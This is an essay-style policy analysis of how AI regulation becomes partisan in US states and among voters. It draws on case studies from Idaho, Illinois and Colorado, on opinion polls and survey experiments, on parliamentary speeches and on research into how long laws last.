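A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew responses from 129 offices in 44 states, or about 2%. Both parties were worried about AI, with 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans calling its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about what government should do, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal regulation. Most of the other Republicans preferred looser government oversight, and only 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves.

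These figures are rough because they come from only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if they were a random sample, the true gap on formal regulation could be anywhere from about 11 to 47 points. A sample this small would also usually miss a real gap of 15 points, so a finding of no difference between the parties is weak evidence that they agree. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also care more about it than the 98% who didn't.

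The laws give a better idea of what turns a shared worry into a dispute between parties. Jacobson and colleagues identify four *partisan triggers*, and the table summarises their findings on each.

| Trigger | Choices that kept both parties together | Choices that split them |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Secrecy, privacy, unknown risks | Racial bias |
| Policy tool | Notice, consent, public records | Reporting by race, duties to prevent discrimination |
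| Stakeholders | Academics; industries that AI threatens | Businesses that use AI, opposed by civil-rights groups |
| Policy area | Government's own use of AI | Private insurance |

The last trigger gives sponsors the most flexibility. Political scientists use the term *policy subsystem* for a policy area, such as criminal justice, together with its lobbyists, favoured solutions and party loyalties. AI could belong to many subsystems, so a sponsor can present a bill as part of whichever one offers the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this *subsystem shopping*.

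### The words that Idaho removed

Idaho's House Bill 118 of 2019 dealt with pretrial risk-scoring tools, which were also at issue in California's 2020 referendum. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and Jeff Clayton, the head of the American Bail Coalition, played a central part in drafting it. The first version would have opened the tools' records to the public and required proof that they were free of bias.

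Supporters of the bill told a House committee that the scores let racial bias into the courts, but this argument went badly. One representative denied that the bias existed. Mark Manweiler, who opposed the bill on behalf of Idaho's criminal defence attorneys, called it "a theoretical potential problem" and said that money bail was already treating poor defendants unfairly. He feared that the bill, which the bail industry supported, would hold up bail reform.

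Chaney and Clayton then changed their argument. Chaney said the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor. Clayton told the committee that transparency was the most important part of the bill, whether or not anyone found a solution to racial bias. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union extended the discussion beyond crime to other government software by describing a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. The lawsuit interested some members who had opposed the bill.

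The committee narrowly approved the bill. Chaney offered to work on amendments, and legislators removed the requirement to show that a tool was free of bias. They kept the public's right to inspect the records, with no exception for trade secrets, and the bill passed unanimously.

The clause they dropped had a technical problem as well as a political one. The dispute over COMPAS had shown that a score usually can't meet two common standards of fairness at once, so if a law required a tool to be "free of bias," legislators would have had to choose one standard or ask developers to do the impossible. The clause they kept lets outsiders check a tool against either standard, but nobody has to do so, and a court can keep using a tool that fails.

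As in California, bail agents had a commercial reason to oppose the tools. They were, in the study's terms, a disrupted industry, and such industries can lead Republicans to support regulation they would otherwise resist.

### Agreement that reopened in Illinois

In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Hardly anyone objected, and two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce even registered their support.

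Two years later, legislators considered an amendment that would require companies to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants, interviewees and hires if they relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". It passed, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it even though it had no enforcement provisions.

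Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the 2019 agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted notice as an undemanding rule that implicitly approved of AI in hiring, while Democrats may have seen it as a first step towards stronger rules. Both parties could vote for it because it left open whether stronger rules would follow. One Democrat, Representative Flowers, had argued that notice might give employers cover without preventing discrimination.

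### Two votes in Colorado

Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of algorithms passed on a party-line vote. The debate focused on racial discrimination, and no academics testified. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it.

A year later, a bill to pause purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools won some Republican votes, including from members who had fought the insurance bill. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour. Two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. The state's association of police chiefs supported a pause.

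The comparison fits the theory well, but all four triggers changed between the two bills, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Legislators may simply be more willing to restrict public agencies than private companies. The study also covers only bills that passed, so a trigger strong enough to kill a bill would not appear in it.

As Jacobson and colleagues summarise it, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues' *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* suggests that individual legislators' party and ideology increasingly affect the politics of AI bills. But whether one party controls the whole state government does not seem to explain which states pass such bills.

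A party-line vote has not doomed the insurance law, which is still in force although legislators have replaced Colorado's broader law of 2024.

### Worry, rules and the names attached to them

Polls often find that Americans of both parties want rules for AI. But worry about AI, support for rules in general, and support for a particular politician's proposed rule are separate attitudes, and the parties can agree on one while disagreeing sharply on another.

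The table below uses surveys from four pollsters. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported on the Pew Research Center's surveys in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,330 adults in February and March (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026), and Fox News (2026) polled voters in May.

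| View | Democrats | Republicans | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Require safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
| Have the government test the top models for national security | 56% | 65% | AI Policy Institute |
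| Coordinate AI rules with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | Fox News |
| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Donald Trump | 73% | 8% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about AI in June 2025, perhaps because Democrats' concern was rising as Republicans' fell. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited had risen from 31% in 2021 to 51%, and the Republican share had fallen nine points since 2023. A year later, the AI Policy Institute found that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the institute used a different kind of sample.

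People can also be concerned about AI without basing their votes on it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported by Jain (2026) in *NEW POLL*, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Senators may therefore lose few votes by ignoring concern about extinction.

Majorities of both parties told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the gap between them was 24 points. When the centre asked again in June and July, mostly of the same people, the overall figure was 68%, up from 65%, a change that could be chance. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose more clearly, from 49% to 61% overall and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, according to the centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

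Some of the 24-point gap may come from the question's wording, since "the government" in 2026 meant President Trump's. A 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found 58% in favour of the government strictly regulating AI, with no party divide, as reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. But in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were also the more doubtful party in February 2026, which the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) described as a change. Democrats usually favour regulation more, so their doubts are probably about the people who would carry it out.

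### What the wording of a poll can do

Support for particular AI rules looks very strong in some polls. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of respondents supported independent review before release and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. An AI Policy Institute poll from the same month found 71% in favour of mandatory safety tests before release and 13% against.

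Much of that difference probably comes from the answer choices. Verasight's published results for a similar question have no "not sure" category, while 16% of the institute's respondents took neither side. Without them, support in the institute's poll rises to 71 ÷ 84, or about 85%. At least some of the people counted in the higher figure are probably undecided, and an opponent's campaign could sway them.

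The institute found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. The highest figure came from a question that offered a choice between safety standards and no regulation. The standards were described as preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the alternative held users solely responsible for illegal activity, an option few people would choose in those terms. The lowest figure, for national-security testing, was still more than twice the share opposed.

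In the institute's poll, Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to security rules such as export controls, while Democrats were more favourable to government-led standards. This fits the idea that how a problem is defined matters. But the sample contained only about 340 Republicans. If it had a similar number of Democrats, chance alone could produce a ten-point gap, and only the 11-point gap on export controls was larger than that.

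The choice of tester has a larger effect. Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. People could choose more than one answer, so the results don't rule out support for a government agency that hires outside experts.

Preemption was the least popular idea in the AI Policy Institute's poll, with 16% wanting to bar states from regulating AI. But another 50% would let states regulate only until Congress passes a law. If they meant that federal law should then replace state rules, about two-thirds of voters would accept preemption in exchange for federal rules. The institute instead groups that 50% with those who want states to keep some authority permanently, and stresses the combined 70%.

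The AI Policy Institute, which argues for AI safeguards, focused its *New Polling* on close House and Senate races, where candidates have the most reason to take notice. Such choices of emphasis can help its cause. But the institute publishes its full questions, and it gave respondents counterarguments to most of its proposals. A University of Maryland poll, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), did much the same and got similar results. Majorities of both parties supported five proposals before Congress after hearing that regulation could harm innovation.

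Some trade-offs do separate the parties. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority chose the rules, but Republicans were clearly less willing to do so. The parties also differ over rules for a model's answers. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans and Germans about adjusting AI systems' answers for accuracy, safety, less bias or social ideals. Supporters of the Democrats and of the German Greens favoured all four kinds of adjustment more than supporters of other parties did.

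### Experiments with candidates and rules

To find out what would happen if one party adopted a popular rule as its own, researchers need an experiment that changes only the rule's sponsor. A poll can't show this, and few researchers have run such an experiment on AI.

The closest study is *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), published by the Institute for Family Studies, which later signed the September letter to the Senate. The researchers surveyed almost 6,200 people, many of them in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Each respondent read about one candidate for Congress, who was randomly assigned a party, Democrat or Republican, and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data centres' power supplies. Respondents then said whether the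 position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own side's voters. Supporting limits on state laws had a less consistent effect. It hurt Republican candidates among Republican-leaning voters in strongly Republican states but helped them among Republican-leaning voters in Democratic states. One explanation is that such limits take power from a Republican legislature in Tennessee and from a Democratic one in California. If so, many voters care less about states' rights as a principle than about which party runs their state.

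The institute had campaigned against preemption, but random assignment makes this comparison hard to rig. A more serious weakness is that people predicted their own votes from one fact about a candidate. Toscano and Stone advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt". They varied the candidate's party rather than a bill's sponsor, and none of the positions involved testing AI.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the rules instead, using a *conjoint experiment*, in which people judge invented proposals with randomly combined features so that researchers can measure how much each feature matters. Across seven countries, people on average preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Neither ideology nor trust in government predicted whether someone wanted AI regulated. But these averages hide at least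 one important division in the United States, where the Fox News poll found the two parties on opposite sides over international coordination.

Wang (2026) registered another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, in August. It asks some participants to think about their economic group and others about their cultural group before they give their views on AI policy. It was due to finish on 1 November and has no published results. With 600 to 800 participants, it can reliably detect only fairly large effects.

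No study yet seems to have shown people the same testing rule and randomly told them that Democrats, Republicans or both had written it. The 65-point party gap on the Annenberg question about Harris and Trump gives a hint of what such a study might find. But the question asked people to judge two politicians, so most of the gap would exist whatever the policy. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI was less partisan than those issues, but by a smaller margin than the questions that didn't name politicians suggest.

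### Signs that the parties are separating

Politicians already differ more than voters do. In 2026, Anusha Mathur classified 256 members of Congress by their bills and public statements for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Nearly 70% of Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of Democrats seemed generally critical. She calls her method subjective, and she moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group after their staff objected that "critical" was too simple. A member can also be enthusiastic about AI and still vote to test it.

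Companies' reputations are becoming partisan too. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military uses of its models, had a gap of only one point. A rule that voters associate with a company may therefore gain or lose support for reasons unrelated to its content.

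Beliefs about AI's economic effects could deepen the division. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. Researchers sorted respondents into four groups by whom they expected AI to help or harm. People who expected AI to replace workers preferred policies that would delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. These beliefs tended to follow party preferences, so a politician could appeal to them.

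### What 33 parliaments discussed

Parliamentary speeches provide a longer record of how parties take sides. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 speeches, of which a language model identified 5,317 as being about AI's effects on work. The model then recorded whether each speaker treated AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what response the speaker wanted. On 538 speeches that a human had also coded, the model's judgement of relevance matched the human's 97.8% of the time. On 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, its coding matched a second person's 85.8% of the time.

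Investment in AI and support for its adoption made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for people who lose out 2.3%. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left treated AI as a threat to work, while 80% to 86% of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

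Most radical-right parties side with the mainstream right, at least on work. This is surprising because earlier research had linked support for the radical right to workers whose jobs machines might take. It also makes Steve Bannon's alliance with progressives look unusual by international standards.

Speakers who saw a threat usually wanted regulation, and those who saw an opportunity usually wanted investment. This suggests that opposing parties are more likely to agree on a rule if they first agree on what is wrong. The exception was training, which all party families mentioned at similar rates. A conservative can support training to spread AI and a socialist to protect workers, much as Idaho's legislators could all support open records.

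Parties in government also spoke more favourably of AI than opposition parties did, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year. Their method cannot show that taking office changes a party's position, but the result matches the British exam dispute, in which parties defended the same kind of formula in government that they attacked in opposition. An alliance against an AI system may therefore weaken when one of its members wins an election. The study covers speeches about work, not votes or debates about dangerous models.

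### How long laws last

Most political science research on whether laws last concerns fields other than technology. Eric Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* follows several American reforms after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and closed many loopholes, but later Congresses opened new ones. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, lasted. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. Patashnik concludes that a reform's survival depends less on the size of its original majority than on whether it breaks up the old arrangements and gives powerful groups a reason to invest in the new ones.

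Also in 2008, Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that Congress was more likely to amend major laws that had passed under divided government, when different parties control Congress and the presidency. Such laws often need votes from both sides, so this finding fits poorly with Bruce Yandle's view that hard-won bargains are difficult to reform. These laws may be changed more often because compromise leaves both parties with something they want to fix.

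Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programmes created from 1971 onwards. In 2010 they reported that a programme was more likely to be cut or ended the further the party balance in Congress moved from where it was when the programme began, so later elections can put a programme at risk.

Patashnik's argument applies best to technical requirements, because companies and agencies invest in those too. Most states that required teacher evaluations to include pupils' growth kept the requirement after Congress removed the federal pressure. By then districts had chosen tests, trained staff and written the scores into their procedures. Publishing one document takes much less investment, so fewer people would lose anything if that requirement were repealed.

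The finding about amendments is harder to apply because some amendments keep a rule useful and others remove the part that mattered. Congress could lower a computing threshold because dangerous models have become cheaper to train, or it could delete the duty to test, as Colorado did. Counting amendments doesn't distinguish between these changes, and it makes a rule that nobody has updated for ten years look like a success.

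Spending programmes also differ from testing rules because Congress has to fund them every year, which gives opponents a regular chance to cut them. A duty on companies remains law without a new vote, but enforcing it still costs money. A study that looked only for repeals would count Colorado's barely funded AI law of 2026 as surviving, even if no one ever applied it.
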